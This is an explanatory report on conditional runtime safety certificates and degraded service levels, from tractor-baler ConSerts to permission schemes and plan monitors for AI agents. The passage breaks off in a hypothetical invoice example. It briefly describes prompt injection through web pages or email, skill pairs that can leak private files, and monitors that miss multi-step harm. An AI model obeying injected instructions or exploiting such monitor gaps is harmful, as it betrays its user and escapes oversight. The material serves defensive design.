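# Degraded Operating Levels for AI Agents That Fail Safety Conditions at Runtime

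## What runtime safety certificates and degraded service levels are

A runtime safety certificate is a safety approval with conditions, some of which the machine checks while it operates. Engineers write the certificate in advance. It states what the machine may do while the conditions hold and, in the versions relevant here, what lesser service remains available when they don't. For example, an automated car might be approved for highway speed only while its sensors can see a certain distance ahead. In fog it would have to slow down, and the same certificate would cover the slower driving. The slower driving is a degraded level, meaning a predefined, smaller set of permitted actions that applies when the conditions for full service fail. The most restricted level, called the default level, has no outside conditions, so the machine can always fall back on it.

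The idea comes from vehicles, aircraft and other machinery. AI agents now pose a similar problem because nobody knows in advance exactly which parts an agent will have once it starts work.

### Agents and the parts they pick up

Willison (2025) quotes a definition from a workshop at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models: "Agents are models using tools in a loop." A language model alone only produces text. In an agent, a surrounding program called the harness finds tool requests in that text, runs the tools and returns the results to the model, which then picks its next step. The tools might run code or call outside services, and Anthropic also counts sending messages to other agents as tool use.

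Many of these parts come together only after the task has begun, often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting language models to outside systems. Anthropic's *What is Model Context Protocol?* compares it to USB-C. To give agents access to a calendar or a database, someone sets up an MCP server for it. According to AAIF, a Linux Foundation project, the server advertises functions that the model can call, along with data and reusable prompts.

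The current version of the standard, which Model Context Protocol (2026) announced in July, has no opening handshake. Each request is self-contained, and a client can use a server without first checking what it can do. Clients may store a server's tool list for a period that the server sets, and they receive notices of changes only if they opt in. An agent may therefore be using an outdated list. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports over 950 servers in Claude's directory. A security survey, *Exposed by Design* (2026), cites an estimate of more than 21,000 MCP-related endpoints worldwide, though its own scans confirmed only about 640 active servers.

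An agent can also hand parts of its task to sub-agents, each with its own instructions and often fewer tools. Anthropic gives the example of a documentation reviewer that can read and search files but not modify them.

Skills, which are add-on bundles of instructions and scripts for agents, can be combined in too many ways to test them all in advance. In *When Safe Skills Collide*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) downloaded 1,520 skills from a public registry called ClawHub. They checked each one against a list of forbidden combinations of capabilities, and 651 passed. Those 651 form 211,575 pairs and about 45.8 million groups of three, and a user may well install more than three.

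Testing the parts one by one doesn't help much either. Suppose one skill can read files and another can send data over the network. Each passes the check alone, but an agent with both can read a private file and send it to a stranger. Most pairs are probably harmless. An automatic scan flagged 22% of them, and when a human reviewer audited a sample, fewer than one in five of the flagged matches were a real risk. But someone still has to look at a pair to find out whether it is harmless.

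Even a complete list of safe combinations would not settle the matter. Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Component Testing*, reviewed 262 papers and described five ways in which agents depart from the assumptions behind component testing:

- The same starting point can lead to different runs.
- Failures often come from the interplay of parts.
- Goals such as "escalate appropriately" resist exact specification.
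- The agent's surroundings keep changing.
- Its behavior can drift as its memory fills up and its software updates.

The list is the reviewers' own synthesis, and it compares agents with a simplified picture of testing; good engineers already allow for some of the differences it describes. But drift is a problem for any certificate that an assessor signs before deployment, because the agent in use next month may not be the one the assessor saw. Drift is also the least studied item on the list, with only 14 of the 262 papers dealing mainly with how validity holds up over time.

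### Rushby's proposal

Ordinary certification happens before a system enters service. Rushby (2008) described it in *Runtime Certification* as a judgment that deploying a given system in a given context will not pose unacceptable risks. The judgment rests on claims about which harms matter and how much risk is acceptable, evidence such as tests and reviews, and an argument that connects the evidence to the claims.

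In much of industry, only the evidence is explicit. DO-178B, the airborne software standard that Rushby used as the main example, prescribes development processes and tests but leaves the claims and the argument largely unstated. This can work very well where technology changes slowly. The alternative is an assurance case, a document that sets out claims, evidence and argument so that a certifier can examine the reasoning. Traditionally, both approaches require a finished system. Rushby worried that developers increasingly settled the final configuration late, sometimes only once the system was running.

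The proposal was to write the assurance case as something close to a theorem:

A₁, …, Aₙ, S ⊢ R

Here S is the system, R is the requirement it must meet, A₁ to Aₙ are the assumptions under which it does so, and ⊢ means "proves". Once the assumptions are explicit, engineers can establish some of them at design time and leave others for the machine to check as it runs, so part of the certification happens during operation. Rushby called this "runtime certification", admitted that the name was provocative, and did not intend the approach to replace testing before deployment.

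Some assumptions are hard to check. In 2005 a Boeing 777 near Perth pitched about because its motion-sensing unit had restarted with two faulty accelerometers, and the restart software was designed on the assumption that at most one could be faulty. Checking that assumption directly would have required detecting which sensors were faulty, which is the hard part of the original problem. For such cases, Rushby suggested a cruder alarm that goes off when software behaves in ways its developers didn't see in testing.

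Unlike a conventional certificate, a runtime certificate contains checks that can fail while the system is operating, so someone must decide beforehand what to do when one does. In slides on the proposal, Rushby noted that a runtime check for a failed assumption would probably need "a sensible recovery action". A violated assumption does not always mean that an accident is near, since the system may not be relying on it at that moment, so the response can range from writing a line in a log to starting repairs.

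The response to a fault can also do more harm than the fault. In 1997 the display software of American Airlines Flight 903 treated a roll rate of more than 40 degrees per second as implausible and triggered a reset. The roll rate was real, and the reset blanked the pilots' screens while they were trying to recover the aircraft.

Rushby observes that a jet engine can go wrong in many ways, but there are only four possible responses: do nothing, reduce power, shut it down or discharge the fire extinguisher. Diagnosis need only be precise enough to choose among those four. Similarly, a machine with a handful of degraded levels should need only enough diagnosis to pick one.

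Rushby also pointed to an older technique, recovery blocks, in which a program has backup versions that may do less than the original. Engineers can verify the last backup to guarantee a safe minimum. Conditional safety certificates, a later framework, include an ordered series of such levels. For an agent, the levels might be read-only access, requiring a person to approve each action, or a ban on delegating to other agents.

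### Degrading, stopping and being safe

Engineers use several terms for what a system does after something goes wrong. In *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*, Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2021) found overlapping and sometimes contradictory definitions of these terms in the automotive literature and proposed their own. Their definitions depend primarily on whether the system is in a safe state, meaning one in which it poses no unreasonable risk. They also consider whether the system still does its job and, if so, how well compared with its nominal (fault-free) performance.

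| Term | Safe state? | Still does its job? | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail-operational | Yes | Yes | At least nominal |
| Fail-degraded | Yes | Yes | Below nominal |
| Fail-safe | Yes | No, it stops in a well-defined condition | None |
| Fail-unsafe | No | Either | Irrelevant |

A car engine's limp-home mode, which lets the driver finish the trip at reduced speed, is fail-degraded. Which term applies depends on where one draws the system's boundary. Suppose two electric motors steer the wheels of a steer-by-wire car, and one develops a fault and stops exerting torque. That motor is fail-safe. If the other motor can supply all the torque the car needs, the steering as a whole is fail-operational. If it supplies less, but enough to steer safely, the steering is fail-degraded. Each label also holds only for a particular combination of faults, and one uncovered combination is enough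 to invalidate it for the whole system.

Agents fit this scheme a little awkwardly. Losing write access removes some of what an agent can do rather than slowing it down. A read-only agent is still fully operational if the user wants a summary of their email, but if they want to book a flight, it stops before the purchase, which is closer to fail-safe. The same restriction can therefore fall under different headings depending on the task, which will matter when assessing how much service a degraded level preserves.

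A system that has stopped can still be unsafe. SAE J3016, the standard vocabulary for automated driving, uses the term minimal risk condition for the stable, stopped condition to which a vehicle comes when it cannot or should not continue its trip. In *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026) follow Stolte and colleagues in distinguishing this condition from a safe state. The fallback brings the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, but the risk there may still be too high.

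Their example is a car that a remote driver is steering through a construction site when the radio link drops. The car could brake in its lane. Several of the same researchers had earlier simulated this response on an urban road with another vehicle following, and concluded that, under their assumptions, straight-line braking can be considered unsafe. Stopping can also cause harm in software. An agent that halts after canceling an old hotel booking but before making the new one leaves its user without a room.

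### A broken part and an unproven condition

A system can drop to a lower level because a component has stopped working or because a safety condition can no longer be shown to hold, even though every component may be working perfectly. People often confuse these two events. SAE J3016 covers both. Brettin and colleagues point out that it calls for a fallback either after a relevant system failure or when the vehicle leaves the operating conditions it was designed for, as when a car with no faults drives off its approved map. The definitions from Stolte and colleagues, by contrast, all start from a fault and rest on the assumptions that the system's specification is sufficient and that its designers have fully considered its technical limits.

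For agents, an unproven condition is the more troublesome of the two events, and conditional certificates exist to handle it. A tool that crashes usually returns an error. A tool whose provider changed it last night may return results that look correct, with no error message for the agent to react to. The condition might still be true, but it can no longer be proven.

Prompt injection is an attack in which someone hides nothing more than instructions in material an agent will read, such as a web page or an email, to make it do something its user did not ask for. OpenAI has written that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", as Fortune (2025) reported, and OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) recommends building systems so that a successful attack can do only limited damage. Such an attack can work even when every component is working properly.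 Once an agent has opened an unfamiliar web page, nobody can show any longer that all its instructions come from its user. A certificate could require the agent to lose a permission at that point, such as the permission to send email.

### Three questions about agents

Formal frameworks offer the most direct evidence on whether degraded levels carry over to agents, because they require someone to write down the levels and the conditions for each. They can show that the idea is coherent, but finding out whether anyone has built it requires looking at products. In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue that an agent's possible failures are too open-ended to list at design time. When the agent's operating conditions no longer hold, they propose reducing its autonomy or permitted actions, or handing over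 to a person. But they say that making guarantees degrade gracefully as conditions drift after deployment is still an open problem.

Showing that a degraded level is itself safe requires a safety argument supported by numbers from controlled experiments, such as how often a person asked to confirm actions approves a harmful one. Incident reports can also help by revealing failures that no experimenter thought to test, though they seldom include the number of uneventful runs that came before.

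The last question is whether users and vendors will accept the restrictions. Laboratory studies can show that a confirmation prompt annoys people, but participants usually don't have to keep using it after the study. Deployed products provide better evidence because their users have work to finish and can switch the restrictions off, and vendors decide how easy that is.

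## How certificate frameworks define and choose degraded levels

To apply Rushby's proposal, engineers have to write down the lesser services, and the conditions for each, in a form that a machine can evaluate while it runs. The most fully developed way to do this is the conditional safety certificate, or ConSert, from Fraunhofer IESE, a software engineering institute in Kaiserslautern, Germany. Other formal methods deal better with some matters that ConSerts cover only lightly, such as exactly when to switch between levels.

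### Guarantees, demands and runtime evidence

According to *WAP: Digital Dependability Identities* (Schneider, Trapp and colleagues, 2021; first published in 2015), a safety expert, an independent organization or an authorized body issues a ConSert during development, after checking the safety argument by hand. The ConSert contains several possible guarantees, each of which holds only if certain inputs are true once the machine is in use.

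Some of these inputs are demands, which are guarantees the component needs from other components. For example, a baler that steers a tractor needs a guarantee that the tractor won't accelerate unexpectedly. The other inputs are runtime evidence, which can be any true-or-false check made during operation. A check might compare a temperature with a limit or test whether two supposedly independent services share a sensor. The framework needs these checks because, as with the agent skills, guarantees about single components can't cover everything.

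A Boolean function determines whether each guarantee holds. Schneider and colleagues write it as a tuple:

(D, R, BG, E, g)

D stands for the demands and R for the runtime evidence. BG is a set of gates that combine these inputs, g is the resulting guarantee, which is true or false, and E is the set of directed edges that connect them all. Together they form a function that can be drawn as a diagram without loops, leading from the inputs to g. A complete ConSert has one such function for each guarantee level of each service the component offers.

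The gates are all AND and OR gates, with no NOT, so an input that changes from true to false can never make a guarantee true. A machine that loses a piece of evidence therefore stays at its level or drops to a lower one. How useful this is depends on how engineers define the inputs. If the evidence is "no person detected", a dead camera might make it true.

Several guarantees can hold at once, so the engineers number them from 1 (best) to n (worst), and the system selects the best one that holds:

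level = min { i : gᵢ is true }

The last guarantee is the default level, so it has no inputs and is always true.

When machines are combined, one component's guarantee meets another's demand, and the evaluation must follow that chain. It starts with the leaf systems, which have no demands on other systems and check only their own runtime evidence. They determine which of their guarantees hold and pass the results to the systems that depend on them, which do the same, until the results reach the root, the application that coordinates the whole job.

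The root is also responsible for overall safety. *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems* (Schneider, Reich and colleagues, 2024) explains that safety is a property of the whole application in its context, which the individual systems don't have a view of. A tractor can guarantee that it will follow speed commands correctly, but only the application that sends the commands has the information needed to determine whether they make sense.

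This evaluation continues for as long as the machines work together. Fraunhofer IESE's *Safety Engineering Lifecycle with ConSerts* distinguishes it from an earlier step at "composition time", when the systems connect and software checks whether their certificates are compatible. If they are, a monitor in each system keeps recalculating that system's guarantees. The certificate's structure stays fixed while its inputs and outputs change.

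### The tractor and the baler

A round baler picks up rows of cut hay, called swaths, and rolls them into bales. Tractor Implement Management lets the baler control the speed and steering of the tractor that pulls it. An optional scanner on the front of the tractor measures the swath so that the baler can set a better speed and path. When a bale reaches a preset size, the tractor slows to a stop and the baler ejects the bale.

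The tractor, baler and scanner may come from three different manufacturers. When Schneider and colleagues wrote their paper, such products worked only for particular pairs of tractor and implement that the manufacturers had analyzed together. With a ConSert, the baler's manufacturer could instead specify what the baler needs from any tractor.

The agricultural safety standard ISO 25119 rates a hazard by how severe the injury could be, how well people could control the situation and how often they are exposed to it. The rating determines how rigorous the protection must be, on a scale of agricultural performance levels (AgPL) from a to e. If a tractor starts moving by itself while someone is nearby, for example, the injury could be life-threatening and nobody could control the situation. If bystanders are exposed to this hazard for 1% to 10% of the operating time, as they might be near houses,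 the protection has to meet AgPL d. At 0.1% to 1%, AgPL c is enough.

Schneider and colleagues use this difference to define three levels:

1. A high-integrity guarantee permits full automation.
2. A medium-integrity guarantee permits the full features only in certain areas.
3. The default guarantee permits only very constrained operation, for example without automated steering or acceleration from a standstill.

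They describe these levels in words. A simplified version in Boolean form, made up here for illustration, needs four inputs:

- **TractorD:** the tractor guarantees protection against self-acceleration to AgPL d (a demand).
- **TractorC:** the tractor guarantees the same protection to at least AgPL c (a demand).
- **Scanner:** the scanner guarantees good enough data (a demand).
- **Location:** the GPS position and a map show that the machine is in an area with few bystanders (runtime evidence).

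The three guarantees are then:

g₁ = TractorD AND Scanner

g₂ = TractorC AND Scanner AND Location

g₃ = true

| Situation | TractorD | TractorC | Scanner | Location | g₁ | g₂ | g₃ | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgPL d tractor, remote field | true | true | true | true | true | true | true | 1 |
| AgPL c tractor, remote field | false | true | true | true | false | true | true | 2 |
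| AgPL c tractor, GPS signal lost | false | true | true | false | false | false | true | 3 |
| AgPL d tractor, GPS signal lost | true | true | true | false | true | false | true | 1 |

Suppose the AgPL c tractor is working in a remote field at level 2 and drives under trees that block the GPS signal. It is still in the same field, with no more bystanders than before, but the software can no longer show where it is. The level therefore drops to 3, and the farmer has to steer and pull away by hand after every bale. The AgPL d tractor would stay at level 1, because level 1 doesn't use the location evidence.

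The farmer with the AgPL c tractor is still better off than with a conventional certificate. Such a certificate can't take the location into account, so the manufacturer would have to assume the worst case, a field next to houses, and the tractor wouldn't get full automation anywhere.

All this depends on the location check being correct. Losing the signal only inconveniences the farmer, but if an outdated map shows a new playground as farmland, the system would grant level 2 in a place that needs level 1. Schneider and colleagues acknowledge that the location mechanism must itself be safe, and then write, "for now let us just assume this can be done".

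The formulas also select a level without describing how to switch to it. If the signal drops out while the baler is steering around a ditch, someone has to take the wheel quickly. If the signal comes and goes, the machine could switch back and forth between levels 2 and 3. The 2024 overview by Schneider and colleagues refers to separate research on how to sequence the steps between configurations.

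### Levels that cannot be ranked

Numbering the levels from best to worst works for the baler because each level permits less than the one above it. Levels in other systems do not always form such a simple order. Schneider and colleagues note that more sophisticated orderings could be useful, but that nobody had yet developed them for ConSerts.

*Specifying graceful degradation* (Herlihy and Wing, 1991) introduced the relaxation lattice, a family of specifications in which the constraints that currently hold determine which specification applies. A program follows its preferred specification while it can satisfy all its constraints. When its environment forces it to satisfy fewer, a looser specification applies, which permits additional behavior that is "undesired but tolerated".

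Suppose several computers share a queue of jobs. If every computer has the latest additions and removals, each job goes out once, oldest first. A computer missing some additions may hand out a newer job before an older one, and a computer missing some removals may hand out the same job twice. Each of these two constraints can hold or fail, which gives four specifications, and the two where only one holds have no natural order. Printing a job twice wastes some paper, but making a bank transfer twice is much worse than making two transfers in the wrong order. A numbered list of levels forces the designer to rank those two specifications the same way in all cases.

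Herlihy and Wing applied the method to crashes, timing anomalies, conflicts over shared data, and security breaches such as a program acquiring unauthorized capabilities. Formal work on degradation therefore covered more than hardware failures as early as 1991. *Contract-Driven Runtime Adaptation* (Kang, Ganlath and colleagues, 2024) describes graceful degradation as a well-studied topic with relatively little work on specifying it formally, and names Herlihy and Wing's paper as a notable exception.

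One likely reason is the amount of writing involved, since ten independent constraints can hold or fail in 1,024 combinations. *Reliability Analysis of Gracefully Degrading Automotive Systems* (2023) contrasts two approaches to degradation. The first is a formal definition that needs a full list of a system's constraints. The second, whose authors objected that such a list is hard to produce, uses a utility function that scores how useful each configuration is. A utility function is easier to write than a complete list, but a configuration with a high score isn't necessarily safe.

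Software can also generate the lesser specifications, though someone still has to define which losses are preferable. *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (2026) does this for a restricted logical language from which tools can build controllers automatically. The simpler of its two methods removes parts of the original specification, and the other makes finer changes to the formulas. The evaluation compares the usefulness of the results, not their correctness. This is sensible because a specification with no requirements would be easy to satisfy but useless.

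### Weakening a promise by degrees

ConSerts and relaxation lattices both work with conditions that either hold or fail. Kang and colleagues start from a different problem. In a standard assume-guarantee contract, a component promises a guarantee G as long as an assumption A about its environment holds:

A ⇒ G

This formula is true whenever A is false. A car whose network is slightly slower than assumed could therefore do anything and still fulfill its contract.

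Their solution is to add a third element, the weakening operator ω, which makes the contract (A, G, ω). The operator takes the amount by which the environment misses the assumption, d_A, and returns the largest amount by which the component may miss its guarantee, d_G:

ω(d_A) = d_G

If ω returns zero, the component must keep its full promise despite the violation. If ω returns infinity, the component has no obligations left, as in a standard contract.

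Their example is adaptive cruise control, which follows the car ahead at a set distance. It assumes that messages about that car arrive within 100 milliseconds. The guarantee has a safety part, that a collision is always at least 3 seconds away at current speeds, and a traffic-flow part, that the gap keeps returning to 20 meters or less. If the delay rises to 500 milliseconds, d_A is 400. A monitor measures this and passes it to an optimizer, which looks for the smallest workable weakening of the guarantee and the acceleration commands to achieve it. Here it finds d_G = 2, and the car follows at 22 meters.

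The operator doesn't determine which part of the promise to relax. By the definition alone, a permitted shortfall of 2 could mean a gap two meters larger or a time to collision two seconds shorter. Kang and colleagues rule out the second reading by separately requiring a time to collision of at least 3 seconds.

They tested the method in CARLA, a driving simulator, with one car following another along a 244-meter path. They ran the scenario at four sensor delays, with and without adaptation at each. Without adaptation, the following car hit the leading car at one delay and nearly hit it at another. With adaptation, it avoided both. These results show that the method can work, but eight runs of one scenario are too few to estimate how often it would.

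The tests also showed that the optimizer failed to find a solution more often as the delay grew, and whenever it failed, the car went back to its original following distance. The system therefore returned to full service, the behavior that had caused the crash, when conditions were at their worst. A ConSert avoids this because its last level needs no calculation. An adaptive contract could also have a fixed default, such as a very long following distance, for when the optimizer fails.

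### Switching while recovery is still possible

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes the Simplex architecture as the last layer of protection for vehicles and robots that use AI. The architecture has two controllers, and the main issue is when to switch from one to the other. The advanced controller performs well but is unverified. The other is simple enough to verify and might only brake, hover or drive slowly. A monitor transfers control to the simple controller when leaving the advanced one in charge is no longer justified.

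The simple controller doesn't have to do the same job. It only has to keep the system safe, or bring it back to safety, within the range of conditions for which engineers verified it. This is why the switch can't wait until something has gone wrong. Call a state recoverable if the simple controller, taking over in that state, can still keep the system safe. The advanced controller may stay in charge only if every state it could reach before the monitor can next intervene is recoverable:

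Reach(x, Δ) ⊆ Recoverable

Here x is the current state, Δ is the time until the next chance to switch, and Reach(x, Δ) is the set of states the system could reach in that time.

For example, suppose a car is driving at 30 meters per second toward a stationary obstacle. Its simple controller can brake at 6 meters per second squared, so the car needs 75 meters to stop. The monitor can intervene every half second. If it doesn't intervene at 80 meters, only 65 meters remain at the next opportunity, and a collision is certain. At constant speed, the monitor has to switch to the simple controller before the distance falls below 90 meters. But the advanced controller is unverified and might accelerate. If it might do so at 2 meters per second squared, the limit rises to about 95 meters.

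Reachability analysis calculates everything a system might do in the next half second. Zheng and colleagues point to methods fast enough to do this while the system is running. The results are only as accurate as the model they rely on. For example, if a wet road limits the car's braking to 4 meters per second squared, the car needs 112.5 meters to stop, so a switch at 95 meters comes too late.

Besides switching, Zheng and colleagues describe shielding, which leaves the advanced controller in charge but rejects or changes individual actions that would take the system out of its safe region. A system can combine the two, using a shield to handle isolated bad actions and switching fully to the simple controller when uncertainty grows or an important assumption fails. Shielding is then a level between full service and the simple controller.

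### What the frameworks assume

The certificates of a tractor and a baler can only fit together if both manufacturers mean the same thing by "self-acceleration" and "standstill". ConSerts therefore need an agreed list of service types and safety properties. Fraunhofer IESE expects standards organizations or similar bodies to write this list, and suggests adding it to an existing international data dictionary. The manufacturers also have to agree who is responsible for the combination. In the baler example, they agree by convention that it is the maker of the baling application.

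Such agreements are realistic in what the framework's developers call a closed ecosystem. Machines from different companies can still join and leave it freely, but they all follow the same rules, and engineers know in advance, at least in general terms, how the machines may work together. Farm machinery is an example. In an open ecosystem, systems from different industries meet without common rules, and nobody can predict which kinds will interact or how. AI agents that pick up tools at runtime often work in conditions closer to these. The developers designed ConSerts mainly for closed ecosystems and expect open ones to need systems that can analyze new hazards while running, which is much harder.

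The tractor and baler can also stand still while the software checks them, and the farmer can help by looking at the coupling and confirming that it is secure. Cars that negotiate the right of way at a crossroads can't stop for a safety assessment, and their drivers can't take part in one. The evaluation has to finish within a strict time limit while the group of cars keeps changing.

Engineers must also foresee every variant. A ConSert reduces an unknown environment to a set of known possibilities, each with its own conditions and guarantees, so it has no tailored response to anything outside that set. At best, some other input becomes false and the system drops to a lower level for a reason unrelated to the real problem; at worst, all the inputs stay true and the system continues at its current level.

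### How far the frameworks have reached practice

ConSerts have existed for well over a decade, but most of the evidence for them comes from their developers. Schneider's doctoral thesis, *Conditional safety certification for open adaptive systems* (2014), found the approach feasible but reported limitations. In the paper first published a year later, Schneider and colleagues wrote that ConSerts "lack the required maturity" and left open how to evaluate them when a system can observe only part of its situation or is uncertain about it.

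Engineers can now draw a ConSert in a modeling program and compile it into monitoring software. Schmidt, Reich and Sorokos built a generator that produces such monitors in Rust and tried it on a robot-assisted manufacturing task. Fraunhofer IESE's *Overture*, the introduction to a handbook for practitioners, says that until now people could learn about the approach mainly from scientific publications.

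Commercial use is harder to find. Fraunhofer IESE's page for prospective customers, *ConSerts*, offers methods, software libraries and communication protocols but names no product that uses them. The developers have, however, reported industrial applications that involved independent certification bodies. The 2024 overview says that current safety standards give too little guidance for automated systems that cooperate, because the standards were written for closed systems with little automation. It describes work on combining all the pieces as "still just at the beginning".

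Adoption of ConSerts may face a circular problem, because a manufacturer gains little from a ConSert until other manufacturers issue compatible ones, and a standards body has little reason to define the shared vocabulary until manufacturers ask for it. Simplex needs no such agreement, since one company can build both controllers and the monitor. For systems that contain large AI models, Zheng and colleagues place certification late in their research agenda, after several unsolved problems.

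### What a proof about a degraded level covers

Each framework's guarantee holds if the inputs are true and the model of the machine is accurate. Within those limits, the frameworks can be very thorough. The four inputs in the baler example have only 12 consistent combinations, because a tractor that meets AgPL d also meets AgPL c. An engineer could check by hand that each combination leads to a level and that none permits full automation with an AgPL c tractor near houses. In larger systems, software can do the same for far more combinations than anyone could test in a field.

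Formally correct reasoning can still lead to an accident if its inputs are false. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a system that converts camera images into a list of objects and leaves out a pedestrian. All the later reasoning relies on that list, so it doesn't account for the pedestrian. They also point out that a monitor can't check every property that engineers have proved. Some properties depend on future events or on physical states that no sensor measures, and others take too long to calculate.

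Many monitors also contain numbers that cannot be derived by proof, such as how uncertain a camera system may be before the car has to slow down. Engineers usually get these numbers from tests. Zheng and colleagues consider this reasonable but warn that such a threshold is still empirical evidence, even inside a formally verified monitor. The requirements can also be wrong. Engineers have to turn "maintain a safe distance" into a precise formula before they can prove anything about it, and the formula may leave out an exception that drivers know.

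The default level depends most on evidence from outside the formulas. Nine of the baler's 12 combinations lead to it, but its formula, g₃ = true, can't establish that a farmer who suddenly has to steer again will do so safely. The engineers need to establish that before they write the certificate.

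## Degraded levels defined for AI agents

The closest counterpart to a ConSert for AI agents comes from access control, the part of computer security that deals with who may do what. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) proposes a method, ACCA, that recalculates an agent's permissions when the reasons for granting them change. The paper doesn't cite the work on ConSerts, but ACCA similarly gives an agent only as much authority as the evidence still supports.

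### From evidence to authority

Shajari's main example is an agent that trades shares. Its owner first sets an authority ceiling, which is the most the agent may ever do. Here, the ceiling allows orders of up to $30,000. Only the owner can change it, no matter how good the evidence is.

The software then goes through the available evidence, such as test results, and keeps an item e only if it passes two checks:

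Valid(e, t) AND Applicable(e, Xₜ)

Here t is the current time and Xₜ is the current state of the agent and its surroundings. Evidence is valid if it is authentic and hasn't expired, and applicable if the assumptions behind it still hold. For example, if someone tested the agent in calm markets and prices then begin to swing wildly, the test report is still authentic but is weak evidence of how the agent will trade now.

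The remaining evidence supports claims such as "the trading model is reliable" or "the market data are fresh". Some claims combine others. For example, "safe autonomous trading" holds only if nine underlying claims all hold, much like an AND gate in a ConSert.

Finally, a policy turns the supported claims into effective authority, meaning what the agent may do at the moment:

effective authority = F(ceiling, state, usable evidence, claims, policy) ≤ ceiling

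An agent's effective authority includes its permitted actions, the largest order it can place, whether it needs approval, whether it can delegate, and an autonomy level from A0 to A4. At A1 the agent can analyze and propose but can't carry out an order. At A2 it can act once a person approves, at A3 it can act alone within limits, and at A4 it can also delegate.

Agents often get approval for an action some time before it takes effect, so ACCA also keeps a counter called the authority epoch. The counter goes up by one each time effective authority changes in any direction, and every approved action carries the number it was approved under. Suppose an order approved under epoch 41 is waiting in a queue when new evidence lowers the agent's trading limit. The epoch becomes 42, so when the order reaches the enforcement point, the numbers don't match and the software rejects it. The agent can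 then apply again under the new limit.

The epoch doesn't cover everything that can go out of date. An agent with a $10,000 limit might have an $8,000 order pending when the compliance department withdraws clearance for that order alone. The agent's general authority hasn't changed, so the epoch doesn't change. Shajari proposes a second, optional counter for such cases but hasn't built it.

### What the trading tests covered

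Shajari added ACCA to an open-source trading program with a simulated broker. In the main test, the market moved into a state that the evidence didn't cover, and then back, while the agent's model, instructions, tools and credentials stayed the same.

| Epoch | Market | Autonomy | Largest order | Live trading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Familiar | A3, executes alone | $10,000 | Yes |
| 2 | Unfamiliar | A1, proposes only | $1,000 | No |
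| 3 | Familiar again | Restored | Restored | Restored |

At epoch 2 the agent could still propose small orders with simulated money, but a person had to approve them and a separate process had to place them.

Another test applied two policies to the same evidence and market change. The cautious policy produced the restrictions in the table. The more tolerant one left the agent at A3, trading live with a $5,000 limit. The policy, rather than ACCA, therefore determines how far an agent should drop when its evidence fails. A company could write a very lenient policy and still follow the method correctly.

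Other tests checked that:

- replacing the model reduced the agent's authority;
- changing the color theme of a dashboard had no effect;
- the software refused an action missing from the agent's list of permissions;
- an order approved under epoch 1 never reached the simulated broker after the epoch had moved to 2.

All the tests passed, which shows that the program follows its specification, but they are software tests by the person who designed the method, wrote the program and has applied for related patents. The tests fed each change directly into the software, so they can't show whether a real monitor would notice that a market had become unfamiliar, or how long it would take. Shajari acknowledges this, and lists delegation, the reversal of half-finished transactions and outside brokers among what the tests left out. The tests also didn't measure how much legitimate work false alarms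 would interrupt.

### Verdicts on single plans

An ACCA level applies to everything an agent does until conditions change, while other systems judge each plan separately. *NEXUS* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that checks an agent's list of planned tool calls before any of them runs and returns one of four verdicts: allow, block, request confirmation or request revision.

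NEXUS applies nine fixed rules, searches the details of each call for things like passwords, and calculates a risk score between 0 and 1 with a simple statistical model. It then goes down this list and stops at the first line that fits:

1. Two or more critical violations: block.
2. One critical violation: block if the risk score is at least 0.75, otherwise request confirmation.
3. A high-severity violation: request confirmation.
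4. A medium-severity violation: request revision.
5. No violation, but a risk score of at least 0.70: request confirmation.
6. Anything else: allow.

On 128 synthetic plans, NEXUS chose the right verdict 64.1% of the time, compared with 36.7% for the rules alone. The whole gain came from 35 plans for which the risk score correctly changed the verdict from requesting confirmation to blocking. The score improved the choice of response but didn't help NEXUS detect more unsafe plans.

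The test plans came from the same templates as the training plans, so Hossain and colleagues treat results of this kind as upper bounds. They also wrote 200 harder plans that avoid the vocabulary of the rules, on which they report 43.5% correct verdicts for NEXUS and 55.5% for GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from 2024 that a current model might well beat. Their own breakdown of the verdicts gives NEXUS 97 correct, or 48.5%, which is still below GPT-4o. NEXUS never requested a revision on this set. Of the 40 plans that needed one, it sent 25 to a person and let 15 run unchanged.

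Rushby's jet engine needs only enough diagnosis to choose among four responses. But on these plans, even four were too many to choose among reliably, which is a warning for anyone designing degraded levels.

Judging each plan separately also misses harm that builds up over several steps. Hossain and colleagues wrote 95 conversations in which the danger was apparent only in light of earlier turns, and NEXUS caught none of them. Once they gave it a memory of the data already exposed, the permissions used, earlier unsafe attempts and money spent, it caught all 95 and raised no false alarms in 25 harmless conversations. Because they made up the conversations themselves, the perfect score is only weak evidence of how NEXUS would perform in real use. But this memory brings NEXUS closer to a standing level, since what an agent did earlier now limits what it may do next.

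### An invoice agent

Several research groups have proposed levels for agents in particular fields. In *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026) review agents that run computer networks and define each level by which tools an agent may use to read, which it may use to make changes, and which checks it can't bypass. They also separate drafting a change from making it. They found fairly strong evidence for agents that read and diagnose, but much less complete evidence for agents that carry out changes.

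*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) covers agents that manage cloud software and varies the degraded level according to the system the agent is working in. The agent can make most changes by itself in a development system, but in the live system it needs approval for any change and may not delete anything. In *Regret Dominates Surprise* (2026), engineers choose the response to each level of risk before deployment, so the model can't choose it at runtime. At moderate risk the agent pursues a weaker version of its goal, and at critical risk it drops the goal and a human caregiver takes over.

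A made-up example shows how levels like these could work for an agent assembled at runtime. A company uses an agent to pay its suppliers. The agent has access to email, a ledger of what the company owes and has paid, a payment tool, and an outside document scanner that turns invoices into amounts, dates and account numbers. It can also delegate questions about an invoice to the supplier's own agent. The certificate has five conditions:

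- **Scanner:** the company has tested the current version of the scanner on its own invoices.
- **Supplier:** the supplier's agent guarantees that it will use the company's data only to answer questions about invoices.
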